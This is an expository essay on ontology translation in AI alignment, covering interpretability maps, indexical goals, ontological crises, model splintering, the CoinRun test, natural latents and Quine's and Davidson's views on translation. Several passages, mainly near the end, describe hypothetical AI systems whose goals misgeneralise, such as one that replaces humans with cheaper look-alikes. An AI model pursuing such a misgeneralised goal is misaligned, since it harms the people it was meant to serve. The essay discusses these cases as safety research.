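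Suppose the added neuron has the value −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and the verb direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. A researcher treats the diagonal between these two directions as one variable. She runs the model on a sentence about one man, but replaces the value on the diagonal with the value from a sentence about one woman. The two sentences differ by 6 on the added neuron, and the swap adds half of that difference to the verb direction. The verb value moves from −1 to +2, so the model writes "are". The model never uses the added neuron, so this connection between gender and the verb comes from the map.

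The researchers call the result a parasite feature and found real examples in language models doing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that agreement under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation, even with linear maps.

Testing a map on new cases is another safeguard. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. It had apparently memorised details of the names instead of finding a general way to read the model. Planning with such a map would be risky for an AI, because its search could easily lead to cases the map had never covered. But passing a test on new names only shows that the map works for those names, and designers cannot test it on every situation a capable AI might create.

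Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network. If it succeeds there, its success on the trained network shows little. Or they can penalise the map for its complexity, much as Hutter added the length of an observer's localisation to the length of a theory. A short algorithm with an enormous map might then score worse than a longer algorithm with a simple one. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy should justify, and an older debate about reading information out of networks never settled the question either. Conditions on the concepts themselves, such as Wentworth and Lorell's requirements for natural latents, may also narrow the choice.

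A less accurate match can be more useful. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that correctly judges whether the two items in a pair are the same, except for one unequal pair that it treats as equal. An algorithm with this exception built into its concept of "same" fits the network perfectly, while one with the ordinary concept fits slightly less well. But the ordinary concept is simpler, and it allows us to say that the network made a mistake. If people kept adjusting a translation until everything the AI represented was true under it, they could never use the translation to discover that the AI was wrong.

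## Concepts that depend on the speaker or lose their meaning

In Taylor's example, Alice wants good food in her own stomach. Suppose Bob has exactly the same model of the world. The best map between their models matches each state with itself, so de Blanc's method would pass Alice's goal to Bob unchanged. If Bob adopts that goal word for word, he will feed himself instead of Alice.

"My stomach" refers to one part of the world when Alice says it and to another when Bob does. A better map between states would not remove this difference, because the states already match. Philosophers call expressions like this, including "here" and "now", indexical.

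### Converting a goal to another point of view

As Taylor argued in 2023, Bob has to convert Alice's goal into one that means the same thing when he acts on it before he can serve her. We can write the goal as a function of a state s and a person p:

U(s, p) = the amount of good food in p's stomach in state s

Alice acts on U(s, Alice), but if Bob copies the goal, he will act on U(s, Bob). To serve her, he needs the function V(s) = U(s, Alice), which has the same value whoever uses it.

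Taylor compares this with the theory of relativity, which converts quantities such as position and velocity from one observer's frame of reference to another's. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, someone on the platform will measure almost exactly 31. The conversion requires only the two observers' relative velocity. Taylor thinks that an AI would need a "semantic theory of relativity" to do the same for the things that goals refer to, and that nobody has worked one out.

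If Alice wants food, Bob only needs to know which person she is. But if she wants music that she will find beautiful, he also needs a description of much of her mind, because he has to know how it responds to music.

Taylor expects human enhancement to need this theory less. If Alice became more capable, she could keep pursuing U(s, Alice) without converting it for another agent. When she helped other people, she would be converting between similar kinds of minds. But Taylor accepts that enhancement could change Alice's values.

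### Concepts with a hidden reference to the speaker

Some concepts depend on the speaker even without a word like "my". Yudkowsky gives the example "easy to understand" in a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), part of a wider dispute about whether AI systems will share human concepts. He expects an AI's ontology to resemble ours most where the AI only has to predict nature, and wouldn't be surprised if it had a distinct concept of an electron. He expects less resemblance in concepts about what an agent can do with things, and least in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the mind using them works.

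How easy a proof is to understand depends partly on the reader. An AI with nothing like effort might instead classify problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them, and it might have no category that matches "easy". Yudkowsky is unsure about this example, because the concept may be general enough for the AI to have a counterpart. But he thinks that human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) are heavily reflective. Another commenter points out that people care about their own feelings and want some control over their futures, whereas a robot that minimises the amount of blue in the universe needs to consider itself only if it is blue.

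In several replies, commenters say we can describe reflective concepts from outside. One says a person could learn, without introspection, to predict what an alien species values and finds easy to understand. Another expects an AI that predicts people well to represent their values explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them.

These replies treat "easy to understand" as "easy for Alice to understand", the same conversion as for food. Bob could measure it by how long Alice takes to read a page and how many questions about it she then answers correctly. The concept can therefore be translated in principle, even for a mind that lacks it. However, the translation must include a model of Alice, and an AI that has this model won't necessarily use it to plan.

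Some commenters also worry about cases where nobody is there to give a verdict. The AI can check its predictions against Alice's answers while she is present, but in her absence it has to extrapolate, and its internal stand-in for "Alice would accept this" may differ from what she would accept. One reply is that someone could always be present, but that person could also be changed. If Alice asks for reports that are easy to understand, the AI could write clearer ones or persuade her that she understands the bad ones. The converted goal has to specify whether Alice's current or later standards count.

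### How temperature survives quantum physics

Other concepts cause trouble because the speaker was wrong about the world. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent faces this problem, but quantum physics provides a good replacement for the agent's old definition of temperature.

In classical physics, the temperature T is given by

kT = 2 × (an atom's average kinetic energy in one direction)

where k is a constant. In quantum physics, let W(E) be the number of quantum states available to a body with energy E. Then

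1/(kT) = d(ln W)/dE

This definition doesn't mention moving atoms, but it still implies that bodies at equal temperatures exchange no net heat. Two bodies that touch can exchange energy, and together they have W₁ × W₂ available states. By far the most likely division of the energy is the one that makes this product largest. At that point, moving a little energy from one body to the other leaves ln W₁ + ln W₂ unchanged, so d(ln W)/dE, and therefore the temperature, must be the same for both.

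The two definitions also agree closely in ordinary conditions, but not at very low temperatures. An atom vibrating in a solid can change its energy only in steps of size ε. When kT is 10ε, the old formula gives 10.008ε, less than 0.1 per cent too high. When kT is 0.1ε, it gives 0.5ε, five times too high, because the atom keeps some motion even at absolute zero. An agent that used the old formula and tried to reach 0.1ε would keep cooling the region for ever.

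The new definition is the natural successor, but the right choice can still depend on the owner's purpose. The agent should use the new definition if she wants the region to draw heat out of a machine next to it, but keep measuring the atoms' motion if she wants them to hold still for a sharp image. In ordinary conditions, she never had to distinguish between these goals.

### When a concept splits or has no successor

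Temperature is an easy case. *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers on AI for typically choosing examples where it is fairly obvious what people would want.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* starts with an easy example and then makes it harder. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, then discovered that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. They might conclude that warmth is an illusion and that nothing has the value they thought warmth had. Arbital instead recommends that, by default, people who discover that X is made of Y should value Y as they valued X, which it calls "rescuing the utility function."

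The default is less clear if people had valued the heat of a fire and the heat of a chilli pepper as one thing. The two kinds of heat have different physical causes, so people could value both or decide that the chilli's heat had never really counted.

People might also value something that turns out not to exist. If they had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, for example, they might have come to value the fluid. The nearest real thing to caloric might be electricity, which is a poor substitute for warmth. Arbital suggests going back to the feeling people had before they adopted the theory and attaching that to the motion of particles. It suggests the same for someone who believed that goodness was whatever God commands and then stopped believing in God. This may also answer Tegmark's example of the AI that discovers there are no souls, since its programmers presumably cared about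 people before they had a theory of souls.

Rejecting every conviction with a false belief in its history can discard too much. Arbital notes that Christian theology seems to have helped cause the movement against slavery. Someone who rejected convictions this way might lose the conviction that all people have rights.

Consistency doesn't settle the matter either, because someone who no longer cares about warmth and someone who cares about the motion of particles are both consistent, and neither has a reason to become like the other. Arbital's case for the rescue is an appeal to people who are still confused and would rather not end up valuing nothing. That is reasonable for humans, but an agent like AIXI-atomic has no earlier feelings to return to, so its designers would have to build the rule in.

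### Ontological crises in people

In 2012, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how people cope when their model of the world changes. He imagined a robot that collects spare change around the house, using a model of everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function no longer receives the inputs it expects, and the robot crashes.

People who learn that they are made of particles can still function. According to Dai, this is because they never replace their everyday model, which contains a self, other people and "dumb matter". They still define their values in terms of these and use physics only when they need a better prediction. A person can therefore avoid pain without deciding which movements of particles constitute it.

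This is evidence that an agent can live with an unfinished translation, but Dai doubts that the method will keep working. If someone copied Alice, there would be two candidates for the person in U(s, Alice). If minds merged, or each copy could vote, people would have to revise everyday categories they had left alone.

Examples of people who have come through a real ontological crisis are hard to find. *Ontological crisis*, a wiki entry, gives the same example as Pärnpuu, the loss of faith in God. Dai replied that this is a small change, because the former believer's world still contains a self, other people and matter. One reader objected that someone who derived every duty from God's will would lose all their duties at once. Dai doubted that anyone's values work like that, and thought such people have many other motives and carry on with those.

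Dai also thought it possible that no acceptable translation exists. Our everyday models did not evolve to make our values make sense in terms of physics, and people dislike moral rules that seem arbitrary. Another reader thought the problem was the opposite, that far too many new goals for the robot would qualify if they only had to make it collect change in familiar houses. Both could be right, since many translations may fit the old cases without people accepting any of them as principled.

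### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when a concept that worked in one model breaks down in another. *“Generalised” models* gives the example of moving from the ideal gas laws to more detailed models of gases. The ideal model treats every litre of gas at a given temperature and pressure as the same, while a more detailed model distinguishes nitrogen from oxygen.

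De Blanc's method produces a single new utility function. Armstrong instead asks how many simple goals agree with the old one on the old cases, and whether they disagree on new ones. Suppose an AI learns to count red cubes in a factory. Every red object there is also smooth, cubic and dark at night, while every other object is a blue, furry egg that glows. Any score of the form

a × red + b × smooth + c × cube + d × dark

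where each feature counts as 1 or 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, gives 1 to every red cube and 0 to every egg. Then a furry red cube that doesn't glow arrives. Its score is 1 − b, which is 1 if the AI had learned to count red things and 0 if it had learned to count smooth ones. The goal has splintered.

The order in which the AI improves its model can hide an ambiguity in its goal. Suppose it notices only colour at first, and carries the goal "count red things" into a larger factory. When it later notices shape, the goal still seems clear, but the original training fits "count cubes" equally well. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the original training cases, not only with the previous model.

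His definition relies on a judgement about which goals are simple. Without that judgement, every change of model would splinter every goal, because "count red things except this one" fits the old cases as well as "count red things" does. Simplicity depends on the features available. A rule that is short when stated using temperature may be long when stated using the difference from normal temperature.

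An AI that detects a splintered goal can ask people what they meant, or act cautiously until it knows. Armstrong argues that designers therefore don't need a perfect model, because they only have to extend a goal to the models and situations the AI encounters. If that works, they need neither a final theory of physics nor a universal framework. But the AI has to notice each splintering before it acts, and one reader warned that no measure of uncertainty will catch every dangerous case in advance.

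### A test of concept extrapolation

Concept extrapolation means extending a learned concept safely to new situations. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tests a method for doing this on a video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. During training the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then placed the coin at random and tested each agent on 50,000 new levels.

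| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that only moves or jumps right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Extrapolating agent that pursues both goals | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| Extrapolating agent after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The standard agent kept running right and got the coin mainly when it was on the way. The extrapolating agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward, then produced two candidate goals, corresponding to getting the coin and going right. In one version, it pursued the average of the two. In the other, a person chose between two pictures, each showing success under one of the goals, and the agent trained on the chosen goal.

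The best agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels, although Armstrong and colleagues say their method solves the problem. Their company, Aligned AI, owns the algorithm, which makes the result hard to check independently. A simpler remedy is to scatter coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained this way learned to find them anywhere. But designers must then know beforehand which features will stop occurring together, whereas the extrapolating agent found the two candidates itself.

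CoinRun is also a weak test of ontology translation, because moving the coin doesn't change the kinds of image the agent sees or the game's physics. A person can tell the two goals apart at a glance. After a real change of ontology, the candidate goals might differ only in ways that no picture would show.

### Who should choose

A concept that depends on the speaker usually has a correct translation. Bob can be wrong about which food Alice likes or which page she finds easy, and he can use evidence about Alice to correct his mistake.

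When a concept splits, the right answer may not exist yet. The designers of CoinRun already knew they wanted the coin, so asking them one question was enough to settle the matter. Armstrong contrasts such cases with preferences that are strong but underdefined, and gives the example of a man who was both a Croatian communist and a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. He could hold those loyalties together while Yugoslavia existed. After it broke up, he might have had to choose between them, and perhaps nothing in his mind in 1985 determined which he would choose. Asking him more questions in 1985 might only have shown how his answers varied with the wording.

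Armstrong suggests extending such values by using people's preferences about how their values should develop, such as a liking for consistency or for analogy with their other values. Where these preferences don't settle the question, he would have the AI pursue a cautious mixture of the remaining options. The designers still make a choice when they decide what counts as cautious.

The owner of an AI has a good claim to decide what she meant by a clean floor, but a much weaker claim to decide alone whether "person" includes a chimpanzee or a copy of Alice, because the answer affects others who may have no say. Arbital considers letting one person see where each way of extending human values would lead and reject any that horrified them. It also gives the objection that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified to learn how little later generations would think of a glorious death in battle,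 and would then have rejected the future that we prefer.

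## Concepts that different minds would share

Bob has to convert "easy to understand" before he can use it for Alice, because what is easy to understand depends on who is trying to understand it. Concepts like a tree or the temperature of a room don't seem to depend on the person in this way. If every capable mind formed such concepts, ontology translation would often mean finding the matching ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds, modelling the same world, arrive at largely the same high-level concepts.

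### Three claims in one hypothesis

John Wentworth proposed the hypothesis. His statement of it, which LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page quotes, combines three claims:

1. The world has compact high-level summaries. For most systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters far away from the system.
2. Many kinds of learner find these summaries.
3. Human concepts are among them.

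*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) illustrates the claim about summaries with a rotating gear. Anyone can estimate how fast the gear turns from the average velocity of any small patch and the patch's distance from the axle. The jiggling of a single atom can't be estimated from elsewhere on the gear, because noise drowns it out within a short distance. Likewise, a mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of the cat's hairs moves.

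Even if the world has good summaries, different minds could use different ones. Suppose one mind tracks the gear's speed, v, while another tracks 0.9v + 0.1T, where T is the gear's temperature. Both quantities are available from any patch. If minds chose freely among such mixtures, no two would have quite the same concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore add that the summaries minds use are discrete. They also claim that a general mind can learn the summaries it lacks, as someone who has never seen snow can learn the concept from a few examples.

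Language is some evidence for the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of its possible meanings before they hear it. But human brains are alike, so agreement between people is weak evidence about other kinds of mind. Trained neural networks also seem to share some concepts with people, though only experiments can show how many.

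### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when one agent's concept must be recoverable from another's. Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of a gas. Each explains what the parts have in common with a latent variable, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other things.
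- They divide the observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.
- Each latent satisfies mediation, which means that once an agent knows its value, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.

In symbols, mediation is

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses within these rules. She has one if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part of the world is enough to determine it:

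Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is a good approximate example. We can measure it from any region of reasonable size, and once we know it, the detailed state of one region gives almost no information about the state of another some distance away.

The proof starts with a fixed value of Bob's latent. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. By redundancy, they are also always equal. Two quantities can be both independent and always equal only if neither varies, since otherwise learning one would tell us something about the other. Each value of Bob's latent therefore goes with exactly one value of Alice's, and the list of these pairs is the translation.

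Alice needs redundancy because Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent. The rules allow this, since once he knows X₁, it gives him no further information about X₂. If Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's whichever one he uses, then X₁ must determine hers. He could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine it as well. A weaker condition is enough only if Alice knows something more about Bob. She may still share many other concepts with him if he happens to think as she does, but this isn't guaranteed.

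The guarantee also holds in only one direction. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, Bob's latent determines Alice's natural concept but may contain much that her concept does not. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and translation only requires relabelling.

### A coin flipped a thousand times

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, and someone flips it 1,000 times. X₁ is the first 500 flips, X₂ is the last 500, and F₁ and F₂ are their fractions of heads. Alice explains the flips by the coin's bias. The halves are independent given the bias, and either half is enough to estimate the bias to within about √(0.25/500) ≈ 0.02.

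Bob may never have thought of a bias. But if he makes the same predictions as Alice, his latent has to carry nearly the same information. He expects F₁ and F₂ to be close, with an average squared difference of at most

2 × 0.25/500 = 0.001

Once Bob knows the value of his latent, the halves are independent, so the average squared difference is at least the variance of F₁ plus the variance of F₂. These variances therefore add up to at most 0.001 on average, and at least one of them must average 0.0005 or less. Bob's latent determines the fraction of heads in that half to within about √0.0005 ≈ 0.02. The latent might be a tally of heads in the first 500 flips, and Alice could estimate the bias from that.

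Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In their example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. If she starts with no idea of the bias and sees all the flips in the second batch, she has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about which side was more common in the first. By their theorem, the coin's bias determines the first batch's result to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, because two batches from such a coin can easily disagree.

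A small change can make a latent fail. Suppose Alice records the bias to six decimal places. The halves are still independent given this number, but 500 flips are far too few to determine its later digits, so Bob can't recover them from a tally. If she instead adds the result of the first flip to her latent, the last 500 flips don't reveal it, and Bob can't supply it if his latent is only the bias. People sometimes care about facts of this kind, such as which of two identical rings is the one from their wedding.

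Some observations have no natural latent. Suppose it rains in each of two towns on half of all days, and the towns have the same weather nine days in ten. An exact natural latent would be something people could determine with certainty from the weather in either town alone. Only a constant meets that condition, and a constant can't explain why the towns usually agree. Alice might use the first town's weather as her latent, and Bob the second's. Both latents satisfy mediation, but knowing Bob's would leave about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Two agents can therefore make identical predictions and still have concepts that don't translate exactly.

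### What the guarantee leaves out

A more capable agent usually predicts better than we do, which violates the assumption of equal predictions. Suppose Bob can watch the thrower's hand and predict every flip. The outcomes are no longer random to him, so he needs no latent to explain why the two halves resemble each other. The theorem doesn't imply that he has any concept of bias, although he could still calculate the fraction of heads.

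But Alice and Bob only have to agree about the observations her concept comes from. Wentworth and Lorell apply this to changes of scientific theory. Suppose an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory's latents explain everything those parts have in common. Then any natural latent of the old theory is also determined by the new one. This would be a good answer to the demand for a theory of everything, because designers could choose a concept that is natural over everyday observations and expect it to survive discoveries about what lies beneath quarks, without knowing those discoveries in advance. They would still have to check that the concept is natural.

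The theorem also guarantees less than it may seem to, because it covers the case where Bob's latent is just the raw record of X₁. In that case Bob has no separate concept of temperature or bias, and the translation exists only in the sense that someone could calculate them from his data. Similarly, the table of predictions for the vacuum robot's world contained no floor.

Even when the information is there, extracting it may be impractical. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling rule that is easy to apply but extremely hard to reverse. The scrambled version of a message contains all the information in the original, so the two are equivalent on any measure based only on information, but nobody could feasibly recover the original from the scrambled version. Their critique predates the 2025 theorem, but the theorem is also about information and gives no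 method for finding a translation.

An approximate translation that leaves little uncertainty on average may still be useless in particular cases, as it is for Carol's nearly fair coins. A planner that searches hard for high scores could find such cases, just as it could find the errors in a map between states. The proven error bound also grows with the number of observations the latent has to link, so it is better to treat the 1,000 coin flips as two halves of 500 than as separate observations, none of which reveals much about the bias.

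A looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent can stay partly uncertain whatever anyone observes, and its guarantees are weaker. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a strict one exists too, with a comparable error. They announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", but later found a step they couldn't repair. The forum version of their 2025 paper therefore lists the problem as open, while a newer note on the original announcement reports another proof. The translation theorem doesn't depend on this conjecture, which concerns how often strict natural latents exist.

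### Dividing up the world

The agents also have to agree on how to divide the world into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner show this with two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Suppose each particle is near +1 or near −1, with a little random jitter. Either particle's position reveals which side both are on, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe a pair of particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and only the centre of mass reveals the side. With the right kind of jitter, these two quantities are independent. The same system therefore has an interesting natural latent under the first description and none under the second.

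Physics may favour some descriptions over others. Influences travel between neighbouring regions, so a division into regions of space and time is less arbitrary than one that mixes the states of five distant places. This argument is reasonable for gases and gears, but it is less clear how to apply it to a company or a marriage, which have no definite location.

The theorem also doesn't pick out individual concepts. If the gear's speed and temperature together form a natural latent, so do any two mixtures of them from which someone could recover the originals. Alice and Bob can translate the pair, but the theorem gives neither a reason to have a separate word for speed. The claim that natural concepts are distinct needs other support, and Chan, Lang and Jenner found no support for it in the 2023 theorems.

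They also found no theorem showing that learners converge on the same concepts. An earlier result, the telephone theorem, shows that as information passes along an endless chain of variables, each depending only on the one before, eventually only the information that is passed on perfectly remains. But useful concepts rely on information that survives only over limited distances. A person standing next to the gear can use its speed, which is lost in the noise by the time it reaches another galaxy.

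The 2025 theorem doesn't need an infinite distance, but it also assumes the agents have already learned their models. Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive reasons to expect agents to learn natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system that can pass only limited information between its parts would tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that each part of the world can reveal by itself, so a system that must handle missing or faulty inputs would tend to track it. Both reasons are plausible, but neither is a proof that any learning method will find natural latents.

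### Whether different needs produce different concepts

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood (2024) argues that minds converge on the same concepts mainly because the minds are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. Someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one. A system with enough memory may store the right action for every situation separately and never group the situations together.

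Harwood gives an example of how different goals could lead to different concepts. Two systems play a game on a grid of 6 by 6 pixels, and each can switch any pixel between black and white. One scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. The other scores for white pixels around the outer rim and black pixels in the 4-by-4 square in the middle. Both have the same sensors and have to use short programs, but the first would probably form the concepts of a top half and a bottom half, while the second would form those of a rim and a middle. Harwood says that if the hypothesis applies only to minds with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

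In an unsigned reply below the essay, a commenter concedes that minds need similar surroundings to share concepts, but not that they need to meet the essay's other conditions. The commenter argues that different senses matter less as minds become more capable, since humans can't see infrared or radio waves but still found both concepts useful. The commenter accepts that if capable, general minds with different goals and limits failed to converge, this would count against the hypothesis. A narrow system may use only a few of the concepts its world offers, but a general one could avoid them only by accepting errors or using vastly more computing power or data.

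This reply provides a test, but a defender could dismiss any system that fails to converge as too narrow. The hypothesis would be easier to test if its defenders said in advance which systems were general enough that they should converge.

If the pixel game sets each pixel at random, however, no pixel gives any information about another. The grid then has no compact summary for the players to find, so all their concepts come from their goals. This shows that a goal can create a concept that the environment alone would not suggest, and some human concepts may be like this. It is not evidence against shared concepts where the world does have structure.

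An AI might still learn them, since people are part of its environment. Another commenter pointed out that if both systems played on the same board, each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves. Harwood argues the opposite using honeybees, which dance to tell each other where to find nectar. People needed years of deliberate study to understand the dances, which counts against convergence by default. But a translator only needs to be able to learn the other mind's concepts, and people did learn what the dances mean.

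### What would follow if the hypothesis failed

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that he and Yudkowsky differ mainly over this hypothesis, and works out what would follow if it were false. He starts with an extreme case where no faithful translation of human concepts into the AI's ontology exists, perhaps because any such translation would be too long to fit in the system.

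An AI could not then follow instructions reliably, because it could not represent what the words mean. An AI that aimed to keep humans around would preserve whatever fitted its own concept of a human, so it might replace us with something that fitted that concept but used fewer resources. Interpretability researchers would find only rough correlations that broke down in new situations. Corrigibility would be possible only if it happened to be one of the few concepts that even an alien mind would share. These problems would get worse as AI systems became more capable, because their concepts would become even stranger.

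In such a world, Wentworth would consider a 99 per cent chance of doom reasonable. If the hypothesis is true, all of these safety methods become possible again. His personal judgement is that there is about a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about the hypothesis. He also calls the extreme case an oversimplification. If the hypothesis failed, he would expect a translation to exist but be very long, so designers would need great precision to build it into the AI.

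Yudkowsky's own comment is less absolute than the view Wentworth attributes to him. He expects an AI to share some concepts about nature and mainly doubts that it would share reflective ones. He thinks more of the disagreement is probably about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at any goal its builders choose, which he doubts even if a fairly short translation exists. Wentworth replies that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. One method he hopes for instead is "retargeting the search", finding the part of a system that searches for plans and giving it a new target. So both think that shared concepts would not be enough to make an AI safe.

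### An AI that thinks in quantum fields

In the discussion below the post, Wentworth describes a toy model of a highly capable AI that doesn't use human concepts. The AI models the whole world directly in quantum fields. People exist in its world model as patterns in the fields, but it never reasons in terms of people, companies or promises. Anyone giving it an instruction would have to specify it at the level of fields. The AI has something close to a theory of everything, but its physics doesn't include a translation between human concepts and fields.

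One reader objects that such an AI could still work out what people mean. Suppose its owner tells it to improve a company in ways she would accept after long deliberation. The AI could predict whether people would count a particular warehouse as part of the company, and whether she would accept a given change. It could then follow the instruction as people understand it.

Wentworth answers that the AI wouldn't need human concepts even to hold a conversation. It could simulate what would happen after each sound it might make, then choose the sound that led to the result it was aiming for. In an exam, it could predict the examiner's physical behaviour without considering what the questions mean. Its goal would still be written in terms of fields. Whatever corresponds to "company" or "accept" in that goal might match the human concept in familiar cases and differ badly in others.

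Another commenter explains how training could produce such a mismatch. The trainers can't point to a person inside the fields, so they reward the AI when its output matches, for example, the answers of a wise philosopher. The AI could produce the same output by modelling the philosopher's opinions, by predicting the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room, or by predicting the contents of the computer memory that holds the answers. Once the philosopher left the room, an AI that kept predicting the sound waves there would be following something worthless.

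One reply is that the AI would get constant practice at reading people's words out of the fields, because it would need to do this to predict any text. On this view, a system that learns to predict the air has failed to generalise correctly, which can also happen to a system with ordinary concepts. This is a fair point, and better training might reduce the problem. But a system with a quantum-field model can go wrong in many more ways, because a person is no simpler to describe in that model than countless other patterns that would have earned the same reward.

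The example is weak as a forecast because it ignores how much computation it would require. On an ordinary computer, writing out a general quantum state of just 300 particles with two possible states each would take about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Wentworth says that he doesn't expect a strong AI to work like this, and that he is partly playing devil's advocate. He argues that different minds would share concepts because doing without them takes so much computation, and the toy model leaves out that constraint. A real AI would have to summarise the world somehow, though it might still choose summaries that people don't use.

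## Translation between minds with no common language

Two minds can share most of their concepts and still not know which concepts each other's signals stand for. People usually learn this from a dictionary, a bilingual speaker or a related language. Someone who received a radio message from another planet would have none of these.

### Radical translation

Quine called translation from scratch "radical translation". In *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist is with a speaker of an unknown language when a rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "gavagai". Philopedia's *Indeterminacy of Translation* explains that "undetached rabbit part" would fit the speaker's behaviour just as well as the obvious translation, "rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one. The linguist could point at the ears, then at the feet, and ask whether they are the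 same gavagai, but the word he takes to mean "the same as" might mean "part of the same rabbit as".

Quine concluded that several complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would say or do in any circumstances. In his view, there are no facts about meaning beyond the patterns of use, so there is no uniquely correct manual for the linguist to find. *Quine’s indeterminacies* (2013) traces this conclusion to his assumption that observable behaviour is the only evidence speakers and listeners have.

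*The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates Quine's argument about what words refer to from his argument about whole sentences. Indeterminacy about what words refer to is often harmless, because a manual that translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" can also translate the number words differently, so that complete sentences still describe the same situations. But mixing manuals can cause errors. A robot asked for two gavagai could bring a single rabbit if it takes "rabbit part" from one manual and "two" from the other.

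The second kind is more serious. In a 1990 passage quoted by EncycloSearch, Quine claims that two manuals can translate whole sentences differently and compensate by translating other sentences differently. Translators using two such manuals could attribute different beliefs, and presumably different goals, to the same speaker. Quine called his thesis controversial.

Researchers studying an AI have more evidence than Quine's linguist because they can inspect and change the AI's internal states. But even this evidence doesn't settle the translation unless they restrict how they map those states to an algorithm, since unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm.

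### A language nobody could translate

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, asks whether there could be a language that we couldn't translate at all. Other philosophers had suggested that people might have different "conceptual schemes", or systems of categories, with no translation between them. Davidson argues that to make sense of this, we would need a way to recognise something as a language without translating it, and he considers two possible ways.

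We can't identify an untranslatable language by checking whether it organises the world or fits all the evidence. Organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so we would have to know which things the language organises. If we could identify those, we would already share much of its ontology. Davidson takes fitting all the evidence to mean that the sentences the language's speakers accept are mostly true. But we understand truth in another language through translation ("Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white), so we couldn't test whether a language was mostly true but untranslatable.

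An intermediary wouldn't help. If we could translate Saturnian and the Saturnians told us that they could translate Plutonian, we would still have to ask whether we had correctly translated their word for "translate". Davidson concludes that we could have no grounds for saying that a scheme was completely different from ours, and that we couldn't say all speakers share one scheme either.

This argument is about what we could have reason to believe, and it doesn't show that minds beyond our understanding are impossible. Davidson also sets aside cases where translation works in only one direction, as it may between people and a more capable AI.

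Most of a language might translate well and the rest badly. Davidson thinks we can make sense of these local failures because the language around them translates well. He imagines a ketch sailing past and a companion saying, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. The companion may have misjudged the boat, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" differently than we do. We can't work out what people mean without assuming something about what they believe, so we have to start by assuming they are right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity.

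If we can translate a mind only partly, Quine's view implies that even the part we understand has several equally good translations. Davidson's view implies that we can describe the rest only by comparing it with that part, and that no evidence can force us to attribute a disagreement to different concepts rather than different beliefs. Suppose an AI reports that a chemical plant is safe and the plant's owners disagree. They will give the AI more data about the plant if they decide its belief is false, but will change how they translate "safe" if they decide the AI means something else by it.

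Charity is risky when the other mind knows more than we do. Davidson's interpreter starts by matching the speaker's sentences with conditions the interpreter believes hold. If we interpreted a much better physicist this way, we could mistake a discovery for something we already believed. Davidson allows for errors and differences of opinion that we can explain, but a discovery may be hard to explain until we have understood it.

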